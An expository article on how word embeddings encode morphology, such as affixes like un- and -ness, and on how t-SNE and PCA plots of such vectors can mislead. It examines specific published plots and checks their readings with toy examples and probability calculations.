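# Morphological structure in word embeddings, and how t-SNE plots of it are checked

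## Word vectors, word parts and two-dimensional plots

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model learns for a word from the contexts in which the word occurs. The individual numbers mean little, but the vectors' positions relative to one another are informative. After training on enough English, for example, the vector for "France" is close to the vector for "Italy". The vectors also reflect a good deal of grammar, although nobody teaches the models any. Because people can't see a 300-dimensional space, researchers often show this grammar by reducing the vectors to a two-dimensional plot and pointing out the groups. *Compositional Morphology for Word Representations and Language Modelling* (Botha and Blunsom, 2014) includes such a plot, in which English negative prefixes such as un- and dis- appear in the same region.

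A plot of word vectors depends on both the training that produced the vectors and the projection that reduced them to two dimensions. Either can create or hide a group of words. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) defend such plots as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

### Parts of words

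A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word. "Unkindness" has three morphemes, un-, kind and -ness. "Kind" can stand alone as a word, but un- and -ness have to be attached to something, and linguists call them affixes. An affix at the front is a prefix, and one at the end is a suffix. The part an affix attaches to is the stem, so the stem for -ness in "unkindness" is "unkind".

Derivational affixes, such as un- and -ness, make a new word, while inflectional affixes, such as -ed in "called", make another form of the same word. By the usual criteria, which Adam Lopez lists in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, an inflectional affix typically keeps the word's basic meaning and part of speech, expresses a grammatical feature such as number or tense, and applies to all words of the same part of speech. Derivational affixes apply more selectively, so English has "unkind"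 but not "unsad".

A lemma is the dictionary form of a set of inflected words, as "write" is for "writes" and "wrote". Derivation creates a new lemma, so the lemma of "unkindnesses" is "unkindness", not "kind".

Spelling matches grammatical form only loosely. The letter -s marks the plural in "cats" but the third person in "walks", so a group of words ending in -s are not necessarily all plurals. "Mice" is plural and "wrote" is past tense, but neither has a separate suffix. English also has relatively few inflected forms. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) point out in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* that most French and Spanish verbs have more than forty inflected forms and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases, so many forms turn up rarely or never in a given body of text.

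### Learning vectors from context alone

The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that the words around a word show what sort of word it is. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea in a fast training method that became known as word2vec. One variant, the continuous bag-of-words model, predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. The other, skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. Most of the later work on word parts builds on skip-gram.

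Skip-gram gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary two vectors of random numbers: $u_w$ for when the word is at the centre of attention and $v_w$ for when it is a neighbour. The program then moves through the text. For a centre word $w$ and a real neighbour $c$ it computes a score, $s(w,c) = u_w \cdot v_c$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It also draws a few words $n$ at random from the vocabulary (five is common) to serve as examples of words that do not belong there. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce

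$$\log\left(1+e^{-s(w,c)}\right)+\sum_{n}\log\left(1+e^{s(w,n)}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the real neighbour's score rises, and the sum shrinks as the random words' scores fall. This shortcut, negative sampling, spares the program from scoring the whole vocabulary at every step; it comes from the same group's follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). Differentiating the first term gives the change that a real neighbour causes:

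$$u_w \leftarrow u_w + \gamma\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u_w \cdot v_c)\bigr)\,v_c,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The word's vector takes a step towards its neighbour's vector, and the step is longer the worse the prediction was. The random words push it away by the same logic.

Word vectors pick up grammar through these training steps. "Cats" and "dogs" both appear near "many", "these" and "are", so training pushes them towards the same neighbour vectors. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) gives this as the reason words with similar contexts converge. But "cats" and "cat" also appear near "fur" and "vet", so topic and grammar affect the same numbers in each vector, and nothing in the formula favours grammar.

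Researchers call this training unsupervised, meaning that nobody supplied grammatical labels such as lists of plurals, parts of speech or a note that un- negates. A model with vectors for parts of words still needs a way to divide words into those parts. Botha and Blunsom used Morfessor, a separate program that cuts words into recurring segments, again without labelled examples. Morfessor also marks each segment as a prefix, stem or suffix, and they kept the marks so that the preposition "in" and the in- of "inappropriate" could have different vectors. The prefix in- has its own vector because of Morfessor, but where that vector ends up, and whether it lies near un-, depends on the training text.

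### One word in three designs

Word2vec stores "unkindness" as a single entry in a table, with no parts and no built-in link to "kindness" or "unkind". Course notes in the University of Notre Dame's *Natural Language Processing* (2023) explain that, given enough text, a computer can learn "walk" and "walks" as if they were unrelated words. Each form has to appear often enough, though, because its vector is learned from its own occurrences. Mikolov and colleagues expected their models to fall short of a perfect score on grammatical questions because the models receive no information about word structure.

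fastText, the design of Bojanowski and colleagues, keeps the skip-gram objective and changes what a word's vector consists of. The program puts a mark at each end of the word, takes every string of three to six characters, adds the whole word as one more item, and sums the vectors of all these pieces. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through "where", whose three-character strings are `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`. The marks matter: the string `her` inside "where" is a different item from the word `<her>`. With $z_g$ as the vector of string $g$ and $G_w$ as the set of pieces in $w$, the score becomes

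$$s(w,c)=\sum_{g\in G_w} z_g \cdot v_c .$$

With its two boundary marks, "unkindness" has twelve characters, which gives 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 strings of three to six characters. The whole word brings the total to 35 vectors. A few of the strings match morphemes (`<un`, `kind`, `ness>`), but most, like `ndn`, cross a morpheme boundary and mean nothing. Training adjusts all 35 vectors each time the word occurs, so the vector for `ness>` changes whenever any word with that ending appears.

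Bojanowski and colleagues tested whether the meaningful strings come to matter more than the others by removing one string at a time from a word's sum and measuring how much the direction of the sum changed. For "kindness", the strings with the largest effect were `ness>`, `ness` and `kind`. For "unlucky", `<un` had the largest effect, followed by `cky>` and `nlucky`, which are not morphemes. These were selected words, so the result is only suggestive. A file labelled fastText may also use a different method. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a version in which the program adds the average of the string vectors to a separate vector for the word.

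Botha and Blunsom represent a word as the sum of its morpheme vectors. They give the example "imperfection", split into im + perfect + ion, and if Morfessor cuts where a linguist would, "unkindness" becomes un + kind + ness. They add a vector for the whole word to this sum. This helps with words like "greenhouse", which means more than green plus house, and it distinguishes "hangover" from "overhang", which would otherwise have the same sum because addition ignores order. Their model is also trained on a different task, predicting the next word from the few words before it.

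| Design | Vectors summed for "unkindness" | Pieces shared with "kindness" | Word absent from the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words (word2vec) | one | none | no vector |
| Letter strings (fastText) | 34 strings and the whole word | 22 strings | sum of its strings |
| Morphemes | un-, kind, -ness and the whole word | kind and -ness | sum of its known morphemes |

The same regularity is worth different amounts in the three designs. Subtract "kindness" from "unkindness" in the morpheme design, and the shared parts cancel:

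$$\text{unkindness}-\text{kindness} = r_{\text{un}} + \left(r_{\text{unkindness}} - r_{\text{kindness}}\right),$$

where each $r$ is the vector of a single piece. Every pair that differs by un- contains the same $r_{\text{un}}$ by construction, and only the whole-word terms can blur it. A constant difference between such pairs is a discovery in word2vec and largely an assumption here. The dots in a plot differ too. A word2vec plot might show "unkind" beside "unhappy", whereas a plot of morpheme vectors has one dot for un-, and the finding would be that this dot lies near the dot for dis-.

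### What "interpretable structure" can mean

Papers that report grammatical structure in vectors may be reporting any of several findings. The simplest is that words or affixes of the same kind lie close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and which words are closest depends on the model's design. For the rare word "tiling", Bojanowski and colleagues found "bookcases" and "built-ins" nearest in a plain skip-gram model, and "tile" and "flooring" nearest in fastText.

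Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "biggest", subtracted "big", added "small", and looked for the closest word other than these three. In well-trained vectors this can yield "smallest". The claim is that the difference between the vectors for two forms of a word is roughly the same for many pairs, wherever the pairs lie in the space. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of some words can also predict a label such as "plural" for words outside its training set.

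None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, suppose each word vector has two numbers, with "cat", "dog" and "house" at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and their plurals at (0, 1), (10, 1) and (20, 1). The nearest neighbour of "cats" is "cat", and the plurals do not form a group. But the step from singular to plural is always (0, 1), and the rule "second number above one half" finds every plural.

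The same six words could also lie along a line, with "cat" at 0, "cats" at 1, "dog" at 2, "dogs" at 3, and so on. The step from singular to plural would still be constant, but no single cut-off would separate the plurals from the singulars, so a linear classifier would fail. In another arrangement, "kindness", "darkness" and "sadness" sit close together, with "kind", "dark" and "sad" in a ring around them. The nouns form a visible group, but the steps from adjective to noun point in different directions, and no straight line divides the nouns from the adjectives.

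Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and fall somewhere between these cases. Mikolov and colleagues mention that words with similar endings can turn up together when one searches in a subspace of the vectors, ignoring some directions. This resembles the first toy case, where the regularity is present but the nearest neighbours do not show it, so a plot made from nearest neighbours would be a poor place to look for it.

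### How t-SNE draws a plot

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), the method behind Botha and Blunsom's plot and a great many others, is such a neighbour-based method. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed it to keep similar points close together, at some expense to everything else. It works on a list of neighbour probabilities in the full space, which stay fixed, and a matching list for the dots in the plot, which change as the dots move.

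For two vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the full space, the program computes

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}, \qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points. The value $p_{j|i}$ is the chance of picking $j$ as a neighbour of $i$ if the chance falls off with distance along a bell curve. The width of that curve, $\sigma_i$, is different for each point, and the user controls it through one setting, the perplexity:

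$$\text{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If the probability is spread evenly over eight neighbours, $H$ is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8, so perplexity works as a soft count of neighbours. The program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point the requested perplexity. Points in crowded regions get narrower curves than points in sparse regions, which removes much of the information about how crowded each region was.

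For the dots $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the plot, the similarity has a different shape:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

The program then moves the dots to reduce the mismatch between the lists, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) describe the movement of the dots in physical terms, with all dots repelling one another and each dot attracted to its nearest neighbours in the original data.

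t-SNE penalizes a plot much more for separating neighbours than for placing unrelated words together. If two words are close in the full space, with $p = 0.01$, but far apart in the plot, with $q = 0.001$, their term adds about 0.023 to the loss. If the values are reversed, so that the plot puts two unrelated words together, the term is about −0.002. t-SNE penalizes this second error only indirectly, because the $q$ values must sum to one and a larger $q$ for this pair leaves less for the other pairs.

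The formula for $q$ also affects the plot. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat page, so the plot has to distort some distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that using a bell curve for the plot as well crowds the dots together in the middle, so they chose a curve with a heavier tail. A similarity of 0.01, before division by the total, corresponds to a distance of about 2 units under the bell curve and about 10 under the heavier-tailed one. Moderately different points therefore end up far apart, and a wide gap between groups in the plot can represent a modest distance in the full space. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) work out how far this exaggeration can go.

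In the early rounds, the program also multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which draws natural groups into tight, widely spaced clumps. The constant was 4 in the original paper and is now 12 by default in scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a popular free implementation.

### Settings, starting points and the contrast with PCA

van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity and called the results "fairly robust" to the choice. The documentation of scikit-learn is more cautious and warns that different values can give significantly different results. The number of points probably explains some of the disagreement. Kobak and Berens got similar plots of 23,822 mouse brain cells at perplexities of 20, 50 and 80, and a noticeably different one at 238. Plots of affixes may have only a few dozen dots. With 50 dots, a perplexity of 30 makes more than half of the data the neighbourhood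 of each point.

The original t-SNE method starts the dots at random positions in a tiny cloud. The function it minimizes has many local minima, so a different random start can lead to a different picture. Kobak and Berens report that the relative position of clusters then depends more on the random start than on anything else. They recommend starting from the first two principal components of the data, which makes the result repeatable and preserves more of the overall layout. scikit-learn made this its default in version 1.2, while NVIDIA's *TSNE*, an implementation for graphics processors, still defaults to a random start. Two plots made with "default settings" may therefore have started from quite different layouts.

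Researchers commonly run t-SNE several times and keep the best map. Van der Maaten and Hinton thought this far less of a problem than choosing a predictive model by its test score, since a visualisation only has to show the data in hand. That is fair for exploration, but harder to accept when the chosen map is itself the evidence that a group exists.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the source of those better starting points, is a much older projection method. It finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot shows each vector's position along the first two directions. The same data give the same plot every time, apart from the arbitrary sign of each axis, and each axis is a fixed combination of the original numbers. The axes of a t-SNE plot have no such meaning, because the t-SNE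 objective depends only on distances between dots and doesn't change when the plot is rotated.

PCA's errors are more predictable than t-SNE's. Dropping dimensions can only shorten distances, so two dots that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full space, although dots that touch in the plot may also be far apart there. t-SNE plots have no such bound, but they preserve neighbours much better. On 15,500 artificial points in fifteen groups, Kobak and Berens found that a standard t-SNE plot preserved 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours and a PCA plot almost none. PCA preserved overall distances better, with a correlation between original and plotted distances of 0.85, compared with 0.51 for t-SNE.

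Two-dimensional PCA plots work poorly for language data because the variance is spread across so many directions. When de Bodt and colleagues projected 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers, the first two components held 6.6% of the variance and the plot showed no clear clusters. A t-SNE plot of the same vectors showed clear clusters by topic. A grammatical direction, like the singular-to-plural step in the toy example, may account for very little of the variance. A PCA plot would then leave it out, however regular it is.

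## Published plots of affixes and how groups were read from them

### The plot of English morpheme vectors

The vectors in Botha and Blunsom's plot come from a log-bilinear language model, which predicts each word of a text from the three words before it. Each morpheme has two vectors in this model, one for its use in the preceding words and one for its use in the word to predict. The program sums the vectors of each preceding word's parts, multiplies each sum by a matrix for that word's position, and adds up the three results. It then scores every candidate word $w$ against this prediction $\mathbf{p}$:

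$$\mathbf{p}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\tilde{\mathbf{q}}_j C_j, \qquad \nu(w)=\mathbf{p}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_w+b_w .$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{q}}_j$ is the summed vector of the $j$-th preceding word, $C_j$ is the matrix for its position, $\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_w$ is the summed vector of the candidate, and $b_w$ is larger for more common words. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities.

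Scoring 60,000 English words is slow, so Botha and Blunsom split the vocabulary into classes of words that occur in similar contexts, about 245 for English. The program predicts the class first and then the word within it. Words with the same grammar tend to share contexts, so the class vectors probably encode some of the grammatical information that the morpheme vectors would otherwise encode. Botha's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2014), covers the same work at greater length and reports that the classes reduced the gain from splitting the predicted words into morphemes.

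Nothing in the prediction task itself forces affixes to have useful vectors. The whole-word vector for "kindness" could do all the work alone, and Botha warns that plain training would favour that outcome, with the morpheme vectors close to zero. A penalty on the size of all the vectors prevents it. Suppose $n$ words share an affix, and word $i$ needs a vector $x_i$ on top of what its stem supplies. The program can split $x_i$ into a shared affix vector $s$ and a whole-word remainder $x_i-s$. The penalty is then proportional to

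$$\lVert s\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-s\rVert^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad s=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i .$$

An affix's vector is roughly the average of what must be added to the stem vectors to fit its words, shrunk a little towards zero. This is only a sketch, because real training adjusts the stems at the same time. The vector reflects what the words have in common when there are hundreds of them, but also much that is peculiar to them when there are only three or four. On this account, un- and dis- end up close together if the average additions for their words are similar.

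The affixes come from Morfessor, whose segmentations are rough. It correctly splits "unsegmented" into the prefix un-, the stem segment and the suffix -ed. But in *nepodkopal* ("did not undermine"), one of Botha's Czech examples, it labels everything after the negative prefix as a suffix. Botha set the program's one adjustable parameter from earlier experience and judged the segmentations informally by looking through the output. English words in the main training set average 1.5 morphemes, so about half or more are not split at all. The model includes whole-word vectors partly to help it tolerate segmentation errors, but a plot of morpheme vectors shows wrong segments in the same way as correct ones.

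The paper describes three groups in the t-SNE plot of the English vectors, and the thesis adds two more.

| Group | Members named | What the members have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Person nouns | the suffixes in "writer" and "humanists", with singulars and plurals apart | meaning, then number |
| Negation | un-, in-, mis-, dis- | meaning |
| Relations | surpa- (presumably supra-), super-, multi-, intra- | meaning, loosely |
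| Spelling variants | -ise and -ize | everything except one letter |
| Suffixes of the same stems | -ize, -izing and -ization, as in "globalization" | the stems they attach to |

The five observations are plausible, but they use different standards of similarity. Singular and plural person nouns count as separate groups, while -ize, -izing and -ization count as one group even though they form a verb, a participle and a noun. If -ization had been next to -ness and -ment, it could have been reported at least as easily as part of a group of noun suffixes. The labels are also a little loose, since mis- belongs with negation only in a broad sense ("misplace" means to place wrongly, not to fail to place).

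Botha and Blunsom cautiously write that the plot "suggests the model captured non-trivial morphological regularities", and they note in the caption that they added the shading for emphasis. Neither the caption nor the accompanying paragraph specifies the perplexity, the starting layout, the number of morphemes in the plot, the rule for choosing them or which of each morpheme's two vectors the plot uses. The paper's main evidence is the model's scores on text prediction and word similarity, and the plot, which takes up one paragraph, is an illustration. It becomes a problem when later readers treat it as a finding, because the sentence about negation prefixes depends on many decisions about how to plot the vectors and read the plot.

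### Choosing what to plot

The first decision in making such a plot is which items to include. He, Wang and Livescu (2016), in *Multi-View Recurrent Neural Acoustic Word Embeddings*, plotted every word in their development set that ends in -ly, -ing or -tion, coloured by ending. The three endings form fairly well-defined groups. They concluded that the plot "confirms that related words are embedded close together", a stronger verb than Botha and Blunsom used.

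Their model learns how words sound. One network, $f$, turns a recording of a spoken word into a vector, and a second network, $g$, does the same for the word's spelling. For a recording $x$, its own spelling $c^+$ and the spelling $c^-$ of a different word, the basic version of the training reduces

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m+d(f(x),g(c^+))-d(f(x),g(c^-))\bigr),$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero when the recording is closer to its own spelling than to the wrong one by at least $m$. The dots in the plot of endings are outputs of $g$, the spelling network. All the -tion words therefore have the same last four letters in the input and similar final sounds in the recordings. Sentence context and meaning play no part in the training, so the groups are evidence about sound and spelling, and the grammar comes along because English suffixes have fairly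 stable spellings. The selection rule works by spelling too. It would take in "thing" and "family" as readily as "walking" and "kindly".

The plot also leaves out all the words that might have landed between the groups. The development set has 3,918 different words, and a plot with three colours doesn't show whether a -tion word is closer to other -tion words than to "ocean". He and colleagues give some idea of the wider picture in the same paper, where they compare the distances between spelling vectors with the number of letter changes needed to turn one word into the other. The rank correlation was only 0.21, and 0.27 when they changed the training to encourage such a match. Sharing an ending is different from having similar spelling overall, so both results can be right, but the correlation is much less tidy than the plot.

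The training set has 1,687 different words, so more than half of the development words were new to the network. The grouping by ending therefore probably extends to words outside the training data, and it is unlikely to come from memorised word pairs.

In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015) describe a model that reads a word as a sequence of letters and slides filters along it. Each filter responds to strings of a fixed length, and the model keeps only each filter's strongest response in the word. When they plotted the vectors of letter strings with PCA and coloured them as prefixes, suffixes, strings with hyphens and the rest, the colours separated. But a "prefix" in this plot is any string at the start of a word, and a "suffix" is any string at the end, whether or not it means anything. Kim and colleagues had also added a special character to each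 end of every word to represent prefixes and suffixes better. PCA only shortens distances, so the gap between the colours must exist in the full vectors, but the two special characters could produce it on their own. Kim and colleagues also found that most of the strings the filters respond to did not correspond to morphemes, though a reader who saw only the plot would probably have expected them to.

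### Colour from known labels

Colouring dots by labels that exist before the plot is better than shading regions afterwards, because the labels can fail to match the layout. In *Explorations of morphological structure in distributional space*, the introduction to five studies of word vectors, Baayen, Brown and Chuang (2023) explain that linguists typically colour a t-SNE plot by theoretically motivated classes to see whether clusters exist. They say t-SNE is likely to show clusters that are truly present, but this does not rule out false clusters. They also call all the analyses "tentative and exploratory", since linguists have little experience with the method.

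In the plots from the Finnish and Russian studies, inflected nouns group by case, and within each case by number. In a conference abstract, *German affixed words*, and a longer article, *An inquiry into the semantic transparency and productivity of German particle verbs*, Stupak and Baayen compare words with affixes, such as nouns in -ung, with particle verbs. A particle verb combines a verb with a small word that can split off, as when *aufgeben* ("to give up") becomes *ich gebe auf* ("I give up"). In Stupak and Baayen's t-SNE plots, German words cluster by affix but not by particle. They take this as a sign that suffixes contribute a steady meaning, while particles mostly help to coin labels for new concepts, with rather unpredictable results.

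The vectors contained information about particles even though the plot did not group verbs by particle. According to Baayen and colleagues, a classifier trained on labelled examples could accurately predict a verb's particle from its vector. The information turned out to be spread across all the dimensions, which apparently makes it invisible to t-SNE. This is a real case of the problem shown in the toy example of "cat" and "cats". The plot is consistent with particles either adding little of their own or adding something that doesn't determine a word's nearest neighbours, but the classifier result is consistent only with the second explanation.

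Stupak and Baayen also plotted shift vectors, which are the vectors of derived words minus those of their base words. The clear clusters in this plot belong to affixed words, except for German prefixed verbs, which tend to sit with the particle verbs in clusters defined by the base word. The plot therefore does not separate all affixes from particles.

Clusters by base word need separate caution, because subtraction can produce them without any help from the language. Suppose the vectors for *aufgeben*, *angeben* ("to state") and *geben* ("to give") all have length 1 and are at right angles, so that they have nothing in common. Then

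$$\cos\bigl(\text{aufgeben}-\text{geben},\;\text{angeben}-\text{geben}\bigr)=\frac{\lVert\text{geben}\rVert^2}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=\frac12 .$$

The two differences are fairly similar only because the same vector is subtracted in both. For the same reason, a verb with many particles would produce a cluster of differences.

Mandarin shows much the same contrast as German. In *Productivity and semantic transparency*, Shen and Baayen (2022) collected about 2,700 two-syllable compounds that share a part in the same position and about 1,100 words with suffixes. The suffixed words cluster in the t-SNE plot, but the compounds mostly do not cluster by their shared part. The exceptions are a minority of shared parts whose regions of the vector space contain no unrelated compounds. Anyone with the vectors can check these exceptions by counting the unrelated compounds in each region.

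Even in a plot coloured by known affixes, clusters can result from how the vectors were built. *An Exploratory Analysis on the Explanatory Potential of Embedding-Based Measures*, a 2025 study of Malay, colours derived words by prefix and reports considerable clustering, which it interprets as a strong correspondence between form and meaning. But the study uses fastText, which builds word vectors partly from vectors for the letter strings they contain, so words with the same prefix share some of those vectors. The clustering may well reflect meaning too, but the plot cannot separate the two causes.

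### Naming groups after seeing them

Where no labels exist in advance, someone has to look at a region and decide what to call it. Belkin and Goldsmith, in *Using eigenvectors of the bigram graph to infer morpheme identity*, did this twelve years before Botha and Blunsom, with a different kind of projection. They took a million words of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, and for each of the 1,000 commonest words they counted which words occur immediately to its left. They linked every word to the 20 words with the most similar counts, and made a second network from the words to the right. For each network they then looked for coordinates $f_i$ that give linked words similar positions, which means keeping

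$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

small without giving every word the same number. The eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian solve this problem, and the first two informative ones became the axes of the plot. (Their version also corrects for how many links each word has.) There is no random start, so the same counts give the same plot, although the number of links was still a choice; they had also tried 5, 10 and 50.

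In the plot from left neighbours, they named one corner for non-finite verbs such as "be" and "make", one for finite verbs such as "was" and "had", and one for nouns such as "world" and "system". They reported little uniformity in the fourth corner. An appendix lists all the words at the tip of each corner, so a reader can check the names. The twenty words in the corner for non-finite verbs include "me", presumably because "me" and "make" both often follow "to". The plot sorts words by their neighbours, and "non-finite verb" is the analysts' description of the result. The English morpheme plot shows shaded regions with only a few examples, so a reader can't check its group names in the same way.

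Belkin and Goldsmith did not think that these plots could settle which category a word belongs to, so they asked the narrower question of whether a suffix has a single grammatical role. Goldsmith's program cuts words into stems and suffixes and records which suffixes each stem takes, such as -ed, -ing and -s for "jump". In all but the 1,000 most common words, they replaced each stem with a code for its set of suffixes, so that all the -ed words whose stems take the same suffixes count as one item. The suffix -ed occurs in 26 such sets, so it has 26 dots. These should lie close together if -ed has a single grammatical role, while the 19 dots of -s should scatter, because -s marks both plural nouns and third-person verbs. To test this, they measured the average distance of each suffix's dots from their centre, on axes that run from 0 to 1.

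| Suffix | Expectation | Left-neighbour plot | Right-neighbour plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| -ed | tight | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| -ly | tight | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| -ment | tight | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| French -ant | tight | 0.063 | 0.088 |
| -ing | scattered | 0.096 | 0.143 |
| -s | scattered | 0.265 | 0.145 |
| no suffix | scattered | 0.312 | 0.192 |

They tested fourteen cases, ten with one expected role and four without. In both plots, those four were wider than all ten of the others. If the expectations were unrelated to the distances, the chance of this in a single plot would be one in 1,001, because there are 1,001 ways to pick four cases out of fourteen. This is a much better argument than naming a corner of the plot, because the expectation comes from grammar and the distances might not have matched it.

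The method still has weaknesses. Belkin and Goldsmith proposed their cut-off for "close", an average of 0.10 over the two plots, only after seeing the figures. Any value from about 0.08 to 0.12 would have separated their cases equally well, so a fair test of the cut-off would need new suffixes. Several of the tight suffixes have only two or three dots, and small groups look tighter than they are. For two dots drawn from a scattered cloud, the typical distance to their midpoint is about 30% smaller than the cloud's true spread. Finally, they measured the distances in the plane of the plot, so any distortion in the projection affects the measurements.

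Some readings of t-SNE plots go further than the plots can support. *Discriminative Acoustic Word Embeddings* (2016), an earlier study of vectors for spoken words, compares two such plots. In one, "programs" is equally far from "problem" and "problems". In the other, "problems" lies between the other two words. The paper treats the second layout as better because it matches the pronunciations more closely, but medium-sized distances in a t-SNE plot can change with the settings. The paper does add that more data and more word types are needed to confirm such patterns.

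### Exceptions and luck

Botha and Blunsom found the English prefix inter- apart from the group of super-, multi- and intra-. They suggested that inter- may be more bound up in words with fixed meanings of their own, such as "international" and "intersection". This is reasonable, and the averaging sketch above shows how it could happen, since an affix takes on the peculiarities of its words. But "supermarket" and "multimedia" have fixed meanings too, so the same explanation would have been available if super- had been the outlier.

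The Malay study has four exceptions, the prefixes peri-, pra-, pe- and se-, and attributes them to too few words. That is hard to dispute for peri-, with three words, and pra-, with four. But pe- has 35 words and se- has 31, and groups of that size can easily show up in a t-SNE plot at common settings. For pe-, fastText may be blending its words with those that have the prefixes per-, pen- and pem-, since they share opening letters. The plot fits both explanations, although they predict different results with more data.

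A made-up example shows how much luck can contribute when the reader is free to look for explanations. Suppose a plot contains 60 prefixes at completely random positions. Suppose also that a linguist could plausibly link each prefix to 10 of the other 59, through similar meaning, opposite meaning, a common Latin origin or a taste for the same stems. The chance that a prefix's nearest neighbour is one of its 10 is 10/59, or about 17%. The expected number of prefixes with an explicable nearest neighbour is then

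$$60\times\frac{10}{59}\approx 10,$$

and a typical random plot would have between 7 and 13. That is already twice the number of groups in the English morpheme plot. A reader who considers the three nearest dots, as most people would when scanning a plot, finds at least one explicable neighbour for about 26 of the 60:

$$60\times\left(1-\frac{49\cdot48\cdot47}{59\cdot58\cdot57}\right)\approx 26 .$$

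Larger groups are much less likely to arise by chance. The probability that all three of a prefix's nearest neighbours are among its 10 is $(10\cdot9\cdot8)/(59\cdot58\cdot57)$, about 0.4%, so a random plot would contain 0.2 such prefixes on average. The negation group has four named members, un-, in-, mis- and dis-. Chance is a poor explanation for this group if the four are one another's nearest neighbours in the plot and the analysts would have checked negation anyway.

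The calculation assumes that the affixes are nearest neighbours and that the 10 acceptable partners are fixed in advance. Sharing a region is a looser criterion, because the person who draws the shading decides where the region stops. A reader who invents categories while looking also has many more than 10 partners to choose from. Five groups with five different kinds of similarity look more like the result of an open search than of a check. The real vectors are not random either, so the relevant question is often whether something simpler than grammar, such as shared spelling, explains the neighbours.

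### What the plots are good for

Plots are still an easy way to notice patterns that nobody had thought to measure. When Belkin and Goldsmith plotted French words by their left and right neighbours, three stripes appeared: feminine singular nouns, masculine singular nouns and plural nouns. French articles differ in the same way (*la*, *le*, *les*), so the stripes make sense in hindsight, but they had not expected grammatical gender to shape the whole picture. They planned to repeat the experiment in other languages with gender.

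The groups in the English morpheme plot lead to predictions in the same way. If -ise and -ize are close because they have the same function, each should be the other's nearest neighbour, or nearly so, in the full 100-dimensional space, and the same should hold for -ising and -izing. If the negation group is real, non- and the variants im-, il- and ir- should join it wherever Morfessor cuts them off correctly, and should do so again in a model trained on different text. If the suffixes of "globalize" and "globalization" are close because they share stems, -ify and -ification should be close as well. To test the explanation for inter-, one could delete "international" and a few similar words from the training text and train again. If the explanation is right, inter- should move towards super- and multi-.

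## What can be proved about a t-SNE plot

Since 2017, mathematicians have proved from the t-SNE formulas alone that sufficiently distinct groups in the full space appear as groups in the plot. But any plot with distinct groups could also come from data in which the members of each group are barely closer to one another than to everything else. If un-, in-, mis- and dis- form a tight group, their vectors may be nearly identical, or the prefixes may have only a slight tendency to occur in the same contexts.

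### From groups in the data to groups in the plot

The favourable theorems concern the early rounds, in which the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant $\alpha$. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, start from the neighbour probabilities and not from the vectors. In their definition, $m$ points form a cluster if every pair of them has $p_{ij}\ge 1/(10nm)$, where $n$ is the total number of points. They also assume that the dots start inside a square 0.02 wide, and that $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ are neither too small nor too large for the cluster. The cluster's dots then contract exponentially fast until the distance between the two furthest apart is at most

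$$c\,h\left(\alpha\sum_{j\ \text{outside}}p_{ij}+\frac1n\right),$$

where they put the constant $c$ at roughly 10. The less probability a cluster's members give to outsiders, the smaller the final clump. The usual settings, $\alpha=12$ and $h=200$, meet the assumptions for up to about 20,000 points.

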